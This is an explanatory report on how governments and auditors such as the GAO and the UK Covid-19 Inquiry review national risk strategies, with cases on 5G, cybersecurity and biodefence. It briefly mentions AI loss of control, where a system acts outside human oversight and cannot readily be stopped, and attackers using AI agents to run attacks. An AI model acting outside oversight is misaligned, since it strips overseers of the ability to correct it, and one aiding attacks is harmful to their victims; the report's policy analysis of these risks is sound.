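# How governments review their national strategies for emerging technological threats

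## What a national risk strategy is and who reviews it

A national risk strategy is a government's written account of how it plans to protect the country from serious emergencies such as wars, floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and long power cuts. Many countries now have one, and some have further strategies for single fields such as biosecurity. In its *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* (2014), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, urged its members to write such strategies. The recommendation has no legal force, but governments that sign up to it make a political promise to do their best. The OECD found in *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* that most of them have since updated their strategies at least once, and that many now publish a register of national risks, which few did in 2016. The OECD (2026) has consulted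 on a new version of the recommendation, citing Covid-19, sabotage and disruption by hostile states, and the growing role of digital technology.

It is easier to write a national risk strategy than to know whether it would work, because most of the emergencies it covers will not happen in any given year, and some have never happened. Governments, and the people who hold them to account, therefore review these strategies before an emergency happens. Strategies are hardest to review when they address threats with little or no history, such as artificial intelligence and engineering biology (the design and alteration of organisms or their parts by engineering methods).

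### Three documents

People use the word "strategy" loosely for three documents with different jobs.

A national risk assessment ranks possible emergencies by how likely they are and how much harm they would do. Britain's assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), is secret, but the government publishes an external version, the National Risk Register (NRR). The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026.

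The strategy itself sets out what the government intends to do about those risks. Under the OECD recommendation, it should identify the capabilities the country needs, state who is responsible for what, and set goals for each phase from prevention to recovery.

An implementation plan sets out who will do what to carry out the strategy, by when and with what money. Some governments also later publish an implementation report on progress against those commitments.

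A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a strategy or a plan. Britain's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 is both. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, described it in the 2026 implementation report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, as a "strategic vision" and the steps to deliver it.

Suppose a dozen firms in a country sell made-to-order DNA, and a person with laboratory training could order fragments of a dangerous virus from several of them and join the fragments together. If the government's documents are sound, the assessment has an entry for the deliberate release of an engineered virus. The strategy commits the government to synthesis screening, which means sellers must check what a customer orders and who the customer is. The implementation plan requires the health ministry to write the screening rule by next June, funds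 ten inspectors, and has them place a fake order every year to test whether the sellers catch it.

A flaw in any one of the three documents can result in the DNA fragments being delivered unscreened. If the assessment covers only natural outbreaks, ministers will spend their money on vaccines and hospital beds, and nobody will ask about the DNA firms. If the assessment has the right entry but the strategy promises only to treat the sick, the plan will be full of hospital exercises and contain no screening. If both are right but the plan names no ministry and no budget, the health and science ministries will each assume that the other is dealing with it. An auditor who read only the assessment and the strategy would miss this last failure.

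A strategy therefore covers a threat only if it names and assesses the threat, makes someone responsible for it, and provides a response that has been tested and funded.

A real case in Britain closely resembles the invented one. Between 2008 and 2019 the government's risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, the coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002. Apparently nobody had checked. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, the Inquiry asked for the plan and never got one. It received only interim plans from two health agencies, one for SARS and one for the related disease MERS, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. The link between assessment and action is weak elsewhere too. The OECD found that, across its adherents, the pandemic had exposed a clear gap in the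 use of risk analysis to decide where to invest.

### Who reviews them

Six kinds of review recur. The table gives their usual form, and the details vary from country to country.

| Kind of review | Who starts it | What the reviewers may see | Must anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh (the government revises or replaces its own strategy) | Ministers or officials | Everything the government holds, subject to clearance | No outside duty; the government decides |
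| Audit | The audit office, on its own initiative or at the legislature's request | Official records, often by legal right, with limits on intelligence material | Usually a duty to reply, not to comply |
| Parliamentary scrutiny | A committee of legislators | Public documents and testimony; secrets only under special arrangements | A reply, by rule or custom |
| Commissioned expert review | The department that wants advice | What the department hands over | No |
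| Public inquiry after a disaster | Usually a minister | Documents and witnesses that it can compel, with limits on what it may publish | No, though refusal has a political price |
| Assessment ordered by law | The legislature | What the officials who write it are cleared to see | They must deliver the assessment; further action depends on the law |

Reviewers with more access to government information tend to be less independent. Officials who update their own strategy can read every secret file, but they are judging their own work. Britain tries to reduce this problem by involving outsiders. According to the Cabinet Office, panels of technical and scientific experts, each led by an independent chair, review every entry in the risk assessment.

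A parliamentary committee can criticise the government freely, but it may have only the public register to work from. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) acknowledges that the British register leaves out some highly sensitive subjects. A committee that finds no entry for a particular weapon therefore cannot easily tell whether the government has overlooked it or chosen not to publish its assessment. This is a real obstacle when the threat is something like an engineered pathogen, because a detailed public scenario might help an attacker.

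The best-known auditor in this field is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress and has its own tests for national strategies. A US agency must tell Congress in writing what it has done about the GAO's recommendations, but it may say that it disagrees and carry on as before.

Commissioned experts depend on the department that hires them, and the department also frames the question. In 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the method behind the 2019 NSRA. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry described the resulting *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* as the assessment's first external review, sixteen years after the first edition of one of the NSRA's predecessors. The government used parts of the advice in the 2022 edition. The Inquiry complained that by 2024 the government had still not explained how it would carry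 out the recommendations more fully.

A public inquiry has much stronger powers. In Britain the chair of a statutory inquiry can compel witnesses and documents, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry quoted at length from risk assessments that remain classified. But it could not order the government to change anything. Under Britain's "lead government department" model, the department that handles a subject day to day also prepares for emergencies in it. The Inquiry recommended that ministers abolish this model for emergencies that involve the whole system of government, and put the Cabinet Office in charge. The government replied in January 2025, and by July 2026 it seemed to have adopted half of the recommendation. That month the Cabinet Office reported that it had strengthened its own leadership role in whole-system emergencies, but it still presented the model as Britain's established way of working.

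Public inquiries also happen only after a disaster. This limit matters a great deal for emerging threats, because nobody holds an inquiry into an engineered pandemic that has not occurred.

A law that orders an assessment avoids this problem, because the legislature can require officials to examine a danger before it has done any harm. Congress has done this for global catastrophic risk, the risk of events that would set back civilisation worldwide. A funding rule can have a similar effect. Countries must produce a national risk assessment to be eligible for the European Union's regional funds, a requirement that the OECD mentions among the uses of its own recommendation. Both methods ensure that an assessment is written, but not that it is good or that a minister reads it.

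Enforcement is the weak part of all these kinds of review. The OECD found few institutions dedicated to holding officials accountable for managing disaster risk, and those that existed generally lacked the authority to change behaviour. Most adherents also had no standing process for learning from past crises, although many had conducted a one-off review of Covid-19.

### Likelihood, impact and the reasonable worst case

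Most of these reviewers will eventually encounter a grid that plots risks by likelihood and impact. Britain scores each risk from 1 to 5 on both. The UK Government guide gives the likelihood bands as below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%. For accidents and natural hazards, these are the chances of the event happening within five years. For malicious acts, the period is two years because such threats change faster. Impact ranges from "minor" to "catastrophic" and covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic cost, and damage to essential services. Canadian officials similarly score scenarios for likelihood and consequence, as Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* explains.

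Where the record is long enough, a risk's likelihood score can be calculated from how often it has happened. A 2018 briefing for Britain's incoming health secretary, reprinted by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year because there had been three in the twentieth century. That is about 14% over five years (one minus 0.97 to the fifth power), far enough inside the 2026 register's 5 to 25% band for a future pandemic that even three events are enough to choose the band.

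The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) bases the likelihood score for malicious risks on the intent of possible attackers, their capability, and the vulnerability of their targets. Officials cannot simply count past attacks to estimate likelihood, so this approach is sensible, but it relies on three judgements instead of a frequency.

The impact of a risk depends on which version of the event one has in mind, since a flood can affect a single cellar or a whole city. British officials therefore score a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, this is a two-week event in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. For a pandemic, half the population falls ill. The aim is to prepare for more than the average event without spending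 more than the government can afford on the worst imaginable version of every risk.

The method has two well-known weaknesses. Readers can mistake the scenario for a forecast, a worry Dame Deirdre Hine raised in her 2010 review of Britain's response to swine flu. The more serious weakness is that one scenario has to represent a whole family of events, so if officials choose an unrepresentative one, everyone who plans from it prepares for the wrong thing. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, Britain's only pandemic-scale scenario was for influenza. The Cabinet Office says it has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

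A risk must also meet a minimum likelihood to be included. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years from the 2014 and 2016 editions. In 2019 they set the threshold at 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. These thresholds are low, but someone has to estimate a risk's likelihood to show that it meets them.

Scoring of this kind suits acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. It does not suit chronic risks, which are continuing, long-term challenges that weaken a country's security or resilience, such as climate change or the spread of drug-resistant infections. The 2023 register left out chronic risks because, the Cabinet Office explained, they needed a separate process. That process produced the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*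 in July 2025, which covers 26 of them. According to the analysis, conventional probability-based assessment works less well for such persistent, interconnected problems, so it relies instead on research literature, workshops about possible futures, and maps of how one risk contributes to another.

Both AI and engineering biology are among the 26 chronic risks, but the AI entry has no likelihood score or reasonable worst case, so planners cannot compare it with a risk such as flooding when allocating money. The same field can also contain both chronic and acute risks. In engineering biology, for example, the gradual spread of laboratory skills is a chronic risk, while the release of an engineered virus would be an acute one. The UK Government guide now requires departments responsible for acute risks to show, at every update, how chronic risks contribute to them.

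### Why engineered biology and AI strain these tools

The pandemic calculation above uses the number of past events, which is zero for pandemics caused by an engineered pathogen. A century without one does not prove that the risk is tiny, particularly when the means of causing one barely existed for most of that time. An official who must still choose between "below 0.2%" and "1 to 5%" is recording an opinion. The Royal Academy of Engineering advised putting less weight on likelihood and more on impact and preparedness. This helps, but it does not determine which of many conceivable catastrophes should get the money.

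Rapid technological change makes the problem worse. The UK Government, citing a 2023 review, said that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. At that rate, it would grow 64- to 256-fold over the two-year window for malicious risks. Even at half that pace, it would grow 8- to 16-fold. Yet ministers promised the next edition of the same analysis only "before the end of this Parliament", which could mean 2029. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended instead that the timing of each reassessment depend on how sensitive the risk is to technological change.

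Another difficulty is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves good and bad ends. The UK Government analysis describes AI as both an aid to discovering new medicines and a possible means of designing biological weapons. A government can build a flood wall without giving up any benefits of flooding, but restrictions on biology or AI reduce research and growth and may prevent cures. The ministry that would have to impose them is therefore often the one responsible for promoting the industry.

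Attackers, unlike the weather, also adapt to countermeasures. A rule that makes large DNA sellers screen their orders may send a determined buyer to a small seller, or to one abroad. The vulnerability score that was accurate when officials wrote it may therefore be wrong by the time the rule takes effect. In a loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it, there may be no hostile person whose intent officials could score.

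Finally, none of these threats falls within a single department's remit. An engineered outbreak would involve the health ministry because people are ill, the interior ministry and the police because it is a crime, the science ministry because of the laboratories, and perhaps the defence ministry if a foreign state were behind it. Under a lead-department model, one of them is responsible for the whole risk. The natural choice is the health ministry, which is well placed to treat patients but not to regulate DNA sellers or software companies. Other departments can then reasonably believe that the risk is being dealt with, as the two ministries did in the invented country.

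## The US audit office's six tests for a national strategy

Since 2004, the GAO, Congress's audit office, has judged national strategies by the same six tests, which it calls "desirable characteristics". It has applied them to strategies on terrorism, cybersecurity, mobile networks and, as a later section describes, biodefence. The tests are good at catching a strategy that has no budget, no deadlines or nobody in charge, but worse at catching one that leaves out a threat.

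### Where the tests came from

Between July 2002 and February 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government published seven national strategies that dealt wholly or partly with terrorism. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives asked the GAO what an effective national strategy should contain and whether these seven contained it. The GAO's testimony of February 2004, *Combating Terrorism* (Yim, 2004), reported that no law or presidential order set common requirements for national strategies and that planners had no commonly accepted list of their own. Laws prescribed the contents of only two of the seven, the National Security Strategy and the money-laundering strategy, and their requirements differed.

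The GAO therefore drew up its own list. Its staff gathered requirements from these two laws and from the one behind the National Drug Control Strategy. They added a 1993 act that makes federal agencies set goals and measure results, guidance from the White House budget office, earlier GAO reports, and the recommendations of three commissions that Congress had set up before the attacks. They also read work by research organisations such as RAND and Brookings, and asked GAO economists how to include costs and benefits. Using their judgement, they favoured items that had support in law or executive guidance and that came up often in other sources. They grouped these into six characteristics, ordered from a strategy's conception to its execution.

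This is a sensible way to write a checklist, but the list summarizes what planners and legislators considered good practice. The GAO did not check whether strategies with these features had worked better than those without them. Yim called the list a first effort that might change, but the GAO was still using the same six headings twenty years later.

The legal support for the six characteristics was also uneven. The GAO found no law that required the terrorism and homeland security strategies to define their problem or assess the risks, so it justified that characteristic with related material, such as the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which orders the Department of Homeland Security to assess vulnerabilities. This weaker support matters for emerging technology because an auditor is most likely to notice a missing threat when checking how a strategy defines its problem and assesses the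 risks.

### What the six characteristics ask for

Under *purpose, scope and methodology*, a strategy should explain why it was written, what it covers and how it was produced. It should name the law or event that prompted it, identify who took part in the drafting, and define its key terms. When the GAO interviewed officials at a dozen federal agencies in 2002, it found no broadly accepted meaning of "homeland security".

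*Problem definition and risk assessment* covers the problem, its causes and its setting. It also calls for an analysis of the threats to important assets and the vulnerability of those assets. If the details are secret, a public version can describe the analysis in broad terms. The strategy should also discuss the quality of its data, including gaps and what the GAO calls "unknowns", which may make up most of the section when a threat has no history.

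Under *Goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures*, a strategy should start with the end state the government wants and work down to specific activities. It should also include priorities, milestones, a way of reporting progress, and measures of outcomes. An outcome measure shows whether the danger has fallen. Output measures, such as the number of inspections in the invented country with the DNA firms, show only how much work officials have done. The share of fake dangerous orders that the firms caught would be much closer to an outcome.

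The *resources, investments and risk management* test covers what the strategy will cost, who will pay, and where each dollar would reduce risk most. Resources include staff, technology and research as well as cash. If the government plans to use regulations, standards or tax incentives to get others to spend their own money, the strategy should describe this.

The test of *organisational roles, responsibilities and coordination* covers who is in charge, both during a crisis and in the years of prevention before it. A strategy should identify the lead and supporting agencies and who oversees the work, and set out how agencies will settle disagreements.

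*Integration and implementation* covers how the strategy relates to other strategies and plans. A cybersecurity strategy should fit with the national security strategy above it, other strategies at its own level, and the plans of the agencies, states and companies that have to carry it out.

### The scale and the 2004 results

The GAO gives one of three verdicts on each characteristic. A strategy "addresses" a characteristic if it explicitly cites all of that characteristic's elements, even without much detail. It "partially addresses" the characteristic if it cites some of the elements, and "does not address" it if it cites none or is too vague. In 2004, team members checked one another's scores, and colleagues who knew the strategies from earlier work verified the summary.

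The table gives Yim's results, with "yes" for "addresses", "partly" for "partially addresses" and "no" for "does not address".

| Strategy | Purpose | Problem and risk | Goals and measures | Resources | Roles | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Homeland Security | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Combating Terrorism | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
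| Weapons of Mass Destruction | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Physical Infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Secure Cyberspace | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Money Laundering | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Of the 42 verdicts, 7 are "yes", 9 are "no" and 26 are "partly". No strategy covered every element of goals, resources or integration. None estimated the cost of the whole strategy or of any single goal, and only the homeland security strategy ranked its priorities. The National Security and Combating Terrorism strategies often assigned tasks to "the United States", so no particular agency could be held accountable if they weren't done.

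The strategy on weapons of mass destruction did badly on defining the threat, the characteristic that matters most here. According to Yim, it described such weapons in the hands of hostile states and terrorists as a great security challenge but gave no details that defined the threat. A classified version contained more on who was responsible for what, but the GAO could not discuss it in public. A low score on a public document may therefore partly reflect secrecy.

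Some of the high scores look generous. Combating Terrorism got a "yes" for problem definition and risk assessment because it had a section on the history, leadership and causes of terrorism. Yet it was not among the three strategies that the GAO named as discussing the importance of assessing risks. The GAO also complained that few of the seven strategies discussed the difficulty of collecting intelligence on terrorists, although four got a "yes" on this test and data limits are among its elements. The GAO calls its lists "examples of elements", which leaves room for judgement, but an outsider could not reproduce these scores from the published rule.

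The scale also doesn't adjust for the type of document under review. The GAO thought it appropriate for the National Security Strategy, which sits above the other strategies, to contain fewer specifics than a strategy for a single field, but still gave it a "no" on five of the six tests.

### The 5G strategy

The GAO first applied the tests to a new communications technology in 2020. That March the White House published a strategy for securing 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, as a new law required. Most of the danger was still to come, as 5G would connect many more devices to the internet, each giving hackers another way in.

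GAO's *National Security* (October 2020) rated the strategy "partially addresses" on five characteristics and "does not address" on resources. The strategy contained no cost estimates. On problem definition, it described the problem and broadly identified vulnerabilities, threats and risks, but it included no risk assessment and gave incomplete information on 5G risks.

Officials from the White House science office and the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration said that the strategy was deliberately general and that an implementation plan would supply the details. That plan was already past its legal deadline of 23 September, and the officials could not say whether it would cover all six characteristics. National Security Council officials declined to meet the auditors, according to *GAO*, an article about the audit in the trade publication Inside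 Towers.

The GAO's one recommendation was that the president's national security adviser ensure that the plan covered every element of the six characteristics. The National Security Council and the National Economic Council, which were writing the plan, did not respond to the draft report.

The *National Strategy to Secure 5G Implementation Plan* (2021) came out on 6 January, three months after the audit. It filled at least some of the gaps by setting out departments' roles and including an activity to assess threats, vulnerabilities and risks to 5G infrastructure. But the GAO recorded in November 2021 that the two councils had taken no action on its recommendation. The GAO had received no further information by November 2025, when the recommendation was still open. An open recommendation may mean that officials ignored the advice or that they never told the GAO what they had done.

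### The 2023 cybersecurity strategy

The GAO has applied the tests to cybersecurity repeatedly. In 2013 it found that the government's cyber strategy documents lacked milestones, performance measures, costs and clear roles. White House staff agreed that more work was necessary but saw no benefit in another document. The budget office nevertheless issued one in October 2015, and the GAO accepted it.

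In September 2020 the GAO reviewed the cyber strategy that the first Trump administration had published two years before. It asked for a risk assessment, performance measures and an analysis of costs. It could not tell who was ultimately responsible for carrying out the strategy, so it also suggested that Congress consider a law putting one White House official in charge. In January 2021 Congress created the post of National Cyber Director, the most concrete change to follow these cyber audits. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, had already recommended the post in March 2020, so the change was not due to the GAO alone.

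President Biden's administration replaced the 2018 strategy in March 2023, and in July it added an implementation plan with 69 initiatives, each with a responsible agency and a completion date. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) scored the new strategy and the plan together. The table compares the result with the scores for the 5G strategy and the 2003 Secure Cyberspace strategy.

| Characteristic | Secure Cyberspace (2004 audit) | 5G (2020 audit) | Cybersecurity strategy and plan (2024 audit) |
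|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Problem definition and risk assessment | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Goals and performance measures | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Resources and investments | Partly | No | Partly |
| Roles and coordination | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Integration and implementation | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The improvement is real, but the auditors also had more material to review. The 5G strategy had no implementation plan when the GAO scored it. In 2024 the auditors read an implementation plan and internal documents, and interviewed the National Cyber Director's staff. The draft report had criticised the plan for not explaining how agencies would work together and resolve conflicts. The director's office then described its monthly meetings and how disputes could reach senior officials, and the GAO withdrew the related recommendation.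 This was fair to the office, but it meant that a "yes" could rest partly on arrangements outside the strategy and the plan, whereas in 2004 the GAO had required explicit text.

The GAO made two recommendations, and the office contested part of the reasoning behind one and rejected the other.

The GAO wanted outcome measures for the initiatives where they were feasible. The office's staff had planned to judge success by the percentage of initiatives finished on time, and 10 of the 11 due by the end of September 2023 were complete. The office agreed that outcome measures would be valuable but said that the cybersecurity field had not yet worked out how to construct them. The GAO suggested counting the alerts that agencies issued and asking recipients whether the alerts had helped. It also suggested counting operations against hackers and tracking losses from ransomware, software that locks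 a victim's files until the victim pays. The Treasury already had a ransomware figure of about $886 million for 2021.

The office replied that these were measures of output. That is true of counting alerts and operations, but not of asking recipients whether their networks had become safer. Ransomware losses are also close to an outcome, although they depend partly on how many criminals are active. The argument would be harder to settle for an engineered pathogen, because there are no yearly losses to track.

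The GAO also wanted cost estimates for the initiatives that justified them, such as hiring more Justice Department lawyers for cyber cases. The office disagreed, saying that budget rules barred agencies from disclosing their plans for future years and that it already guided their spending through a yearly memorandum of priorities. The rules make it hard to publish an estimate, but they do not prevent officials from working one out. The GAO's most persistent complaint in these audits is missing cost information, which it raised in 2004, 2013, 2020 and 2024.

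Both recommendations in GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) were still open as of August 2025, according to the report's public page. The Office of the National Cyber Director expected to meet the one on outcome measures with a 2026 update to the implementation plan. In July 2024 it had repeated its disagreement with the one on costs, and it had given no further news.

### The strategy that replaced it

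On 6 March 2026, before any such update appeared, the White House released President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as the successor to the 2023 strategy. It is seven pages long, notably shorter than the previous two (Defense One, *Trump's new cyber strategy calls for tougher responses to threats*, 2026).

The National Cyber Director had said that an action plan would accompany the strategy, but apparently none did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), a briefing for legislators written five days after the release. In June, the White House's *Office of The National Cyber Director* page listed the strategy but no plan.

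A Congressional Research Service briefing outlines six pillars, two of which involve AI. The government wants to use AI tools to defend federal networks, keep the United States ahead in AI, and persuade other countries to adopt American systems. The briefing does not mention attackers' use of AI, but it is short and may leave things out.

It is unclear whether the GAO has reviewed the new strategy. If the GAO scored it as it scored the 5G strategy, the new strategy would probably do badly on resources and performance measures, because it is short and general and has no plan. The White House could reply, as it did in 2020, that the details belong in a later document. Replacing a strategy also doesn't necessarily end the GAO's objections to the old one. The GAO carried its 2020 recommendations over from the 2018 strategy to the 2023 one, and it could do so again.

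### Technology assessments

The GAO also carries out technology assessments, in which its staff study what a technology can do, who is using it and what problems it causes, without evaluating a strategy.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) is a recent example. It covers how AI has helped attackers, how defenders use it, the difficulties they meet, and what policymakers could do. GAO staff reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts.

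They found that AI mostly magnifies familiar attacks. It helps criminals write convincing fraudulent messages, fake voices and images, choose targets more precisely and work faster. More recently, attackers have begun using AI agents, which can pursue a complicated task with little human input, to carry out several stages of an attack.

The GAO gives two examples from industry reports. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill reportedly used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords. In June, investigators described an attacker who used AI agents to search security research for new techniques and to test malicious code against security products. These cases show that such attacks happen, but not how common they are.

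Defenders also benefit from AI, which they use to monitor network traffic and find flaws in software. The GAO reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so anyone writing a risk assessment must estimate attackers' capability without an agreed way to measure it. AI security tools can also give attackers new openings. The experts also complained of high costs, a shortage of skills, fragmented regulation and too little data sharing.

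The assessment ends with 16 policy options under four goals: closing gaps in cybersecurity guidance and practice, filling research gaps, governing AI tools throughout their use, and strengthening the workforce. Some are cautious, such as sharing threat information better. Others would restrict how organisations use AI, for example by requiring a person's approval before an AI security tool takes a consequential action, or by keeping autonomous AI out of consequential functions until someone has certified it.

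The assessment offers what the GAO calls a menu of options for legislatures, agencies, standards bodies and companies in general, so no particular official has to accept or reject them. In its 2024 audit, by contrast, the GAO told the National Cyber Director to do two things, and could later report that neither was finished. The assessment contains far more about how AI is affecting cybersecurity, but it is less useful for holding anyone to account.

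The GAO can audit a strategy and assess the technology it covers separately. Its audit of the 5G strategy compared the document with a checklist. A month later, in November 2020, it published a technology assessment of 5G that drew on a meeting where 17 experts discussed the technology's performance and use.

### Whether a strategy can pass and still miss a threat

No government is required to meet the six tests. Yim acknowledged that most of the 2004 strategies did not have to include these features. This limits what the audits can change, though the GAO can still embarrass officials and give Congress questions to ask.

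The deeper problem is that a strategy could have all six characteristics and still overlook a new danger. Suppose the invented country publishes a biosecurity strategy that deals only with natural outbreaks. The strategy states its purpose, names everyone consulted, sets dated goals and provides a full budget. It also puts the health ministry in charge and is linked to every hospital's emergency plan. It would earn a "yes" on five characteristics, because each is judged within the scope the strategy sets for itself. A careful analysis of influenza might earn it the sixth, even though the strategy would not mention the DNA sellers.

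A defender of the method would reply that the test for problem definition and risk assessment exists to prevent this. A competent auditor should mark down a biosecurity strategy that has no analysis of engineered pathogens, because its account of the threats is incomplete. The strategy must also discuss what is not known, which leaves room for dangers that are plausible but hard to estimate. And it must state its scope, so readers can see if that scope is too narrow. The 5G audit supports this reply, since the GAO withheld a "yes" partly because the strategy's information on 5G risks was incomplete.

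The 2024 audit supports it much less. The GAO gave the 2023 strategy and its plan a "yes" on this characteristic, although it said they identified where risk assessments would be needed in the future. One initiative told agencies to analyse the cyber risks in the industries they oversee. The GAO judged that this material met only part of its 2020 request for a risk assessment. Assessments that had not yet been done could not show what the strategy had missed. In explaining the verdict, the GAO cited the strategy's discussion of emerging trends and hostile actors, but it did not ask which trends the strategy should cover or mention AI.

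The reply therefore works only if the auditor looks for omissions, which the published scale does not require. An auditor can confirm from the text alone that a strategy contains a threat analysis, but needs a list of threats from another source to notice that one is missing. Even then, the strategy would lose marks on only one of the six characteristics, although its budget, goals and division of labour would also leave out that threat.

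The GAO is well placed to supply such a list because its technology assessments nearly amount to one. An auditor who had read the November 2026 assessment could ask whether the new cyber strategy prepares for attacks run largely by AI agents, which agency would respond, and whether anyone has tested the response.

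## The US biodefence strategy: audited in 2020, rewritten in 2022

In September 2018 the White House published a biodefence strategy covering natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and biological attacks. The GAO reviewed it in February 2020 and made four recommendations, of which the health department carried out one. In October 2022 the White House rewrote the strategy and disbanded the team that would have carried out the other three. None of the four concerned engineered pathogens, made-to-order DNA or AI, so even if the government had carried them all out, it would still have had to identify those threats itself.

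### The 2018 strategy

In a defence law signed in December 2016, Congress required the departments of Defense, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, and Agriculture to write the strategy and an implementation plan together, and required the GAO to review the result. The GAO had been calling for such a strategy, and for clearer leadership, since 2011. An expert panel now called the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had recommended one in 2015. Once officials began work, they decided that four departments were too few. According to a White House account kept by The American Presidency Project, 15 departments and agencies have a part in biodefence, plus the intelligence services.

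The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy* had five goals: to understand biological risks, prevent incidents, prepare for them, respond quickly, and help the country recover. It listed more than 240 activities under these goals.

A presidential memorandum issued the same day set out who would run the strategy. The health secretary chaired a Biodefense Steering Committee of eight agency heads. A Biodefense Coordination Team, based in the health department and staffed from many agencies, did the daily work. The president's national security adviser continued to lead on policy. *White House shines high-level spotlight on biodefense*, an article from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, reported that some experts praised the strategy's breadth and the attention it received from the top of government.

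The most ambitious part was a yearly data collection, in which each agency had to list all its biodefence programmes, projects and activities, with their budgets, and report any gaps it saw. The Coordination Team would then compare the lists with the strategy's goals to find gaps, shortfalls and duplication. Officials would use the results to write joint guidance, updated every year, for agencies to consider when they asked for money. If the process worked, a department might give up one of its own programmes, which departments rarely do willingly, because another department had a more dangerous gap to fill.

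### What the GAO found in 2020

For GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020), auditors interviewed officials from the eight agencies in two rounds and read documents the agencies had produced. The auditors drew on the six characteristics described in the previous section and on GAO's guidance about managing risk and how agencies work together. They could not directly interview the experts at the National Security Council, the White House body that had to approve much of the work.

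Officials from six of the eight agencies called the process for finding gaps somewhat well designed, and officials from the other two called it very well designed. All of them said it was too early to tell whether it would work. The GAO also thought the approach was promising. Most of its criticism was about what would happen after the agencies submitted their lists.

The lists were not fully reliable. Officials from four agencies said biodefence spending was hard to count without its own budget line. Where one programme prepared for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks together, they had to estimate the biological share. One agency had nobody working on the exercise full time, and another had to bring in staff from its comptroller's office because its policy managers could not produce the budget figures. Some officials warned of "garbage in, garbage out" if these first-year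 numbers became the baseline for later years.

The Coordination Team had no written method for analysing the data. The memorandum did not define "gap", "shortfall" or "redundancy", and officials from four agencies were unsure how their information would be used to find gaps or set priorities. The exercise also focused on federal programmes, although state and local governments and private companies own many of the resources the country would need in an outbreak. The team could therefore report a gap that a state laboratory already fills, or miss one because everyone assumes a company will fill it.

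The weakest part was joint decision-making. When the GAO asked how agencies would agree to move money or take on new work, health officials pointed to existing White House procedures. The auditors found no steps for reaching such a decision in the two presidential memorandums that set out those procedures. Officials from four of the eight agencies said that the Steering Committee had no authority over how an agency spent its money, and officials from four were reluctant to shift resources away from their core missions. Officials from only one agency thought that the governing bodies were well placed to assign new responsibilities when someone found a gap.

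This last figure matters most for emerging technology. A threat that did not exist when Congress divided work among agencies will usually first appear as a gap that no agency is responsible for. That gap will remain if the process can find it but cannot assign it to anyone.

Congress also did not provide the $5 million that the health department requested for the 2020 budget year to administer the strategy. The memorandum had set a 120-day deadline, ending in January 2019, for metrics, milestones and agency roles, but National Security Council staff still had not approved them a year later. Officials from two agencies said that turnover among the council's staff had caused a loss of momentum. According to HSToday's trade-press report *National Biodefense Strategy Hampered by Muddled Roles and Responsibilities, GAO Finds*, former senator Joe Lieberman, co-chairman of the Bipartisan Commission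 on Biodefense, called the strategy "a good document" but said that its implementation had slowed more than it should have.

The health department agreed with all four recommendations but disputed the scope of one, under which the Coordination Team would account for resources outside the federal government. The department replied that the memorandum did not formally charge the team with doing so. The GAO answered that the 2016 law and the strategy both extended beyond the federal government, and that the department should do it regardless of the memorandum. The GAO's reading of the law was the better one, but it meant that a small team without its own budget would have to survey resources across the whole country.

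### One recommendation carried out, nineteen closed

The GAO later recorded what became of its advice.

| What the GAO asked for in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A plan to help agencies adapt to joint working and learn from the first year's problems | The health department took some steps; closed as no longer valid |
| A written method for analysing the data, covering nonfederal resources | Closed as no longer valid |
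| A plan to staff and fund the Coordination Team | The department sought money for its own work, without a plan for the whole team; closed as no longer valid |
| Written rules for making and enforcing joint decisions | The team finished guidance in August 2020; closed as implemented |

The August 2020 guidance let every member of the Coordination Team suggest priorities, which the team discussed and put to a weighted vote. The Steering Committee then reviewed and approved the result. Charters set out each group's role. This process gave agencies a way to agree on priorities but apparently did less to enforce them, because the GAO's account mentions no power to make an agency that lost the vote change its spending. The arrangement lasted a little over two years.

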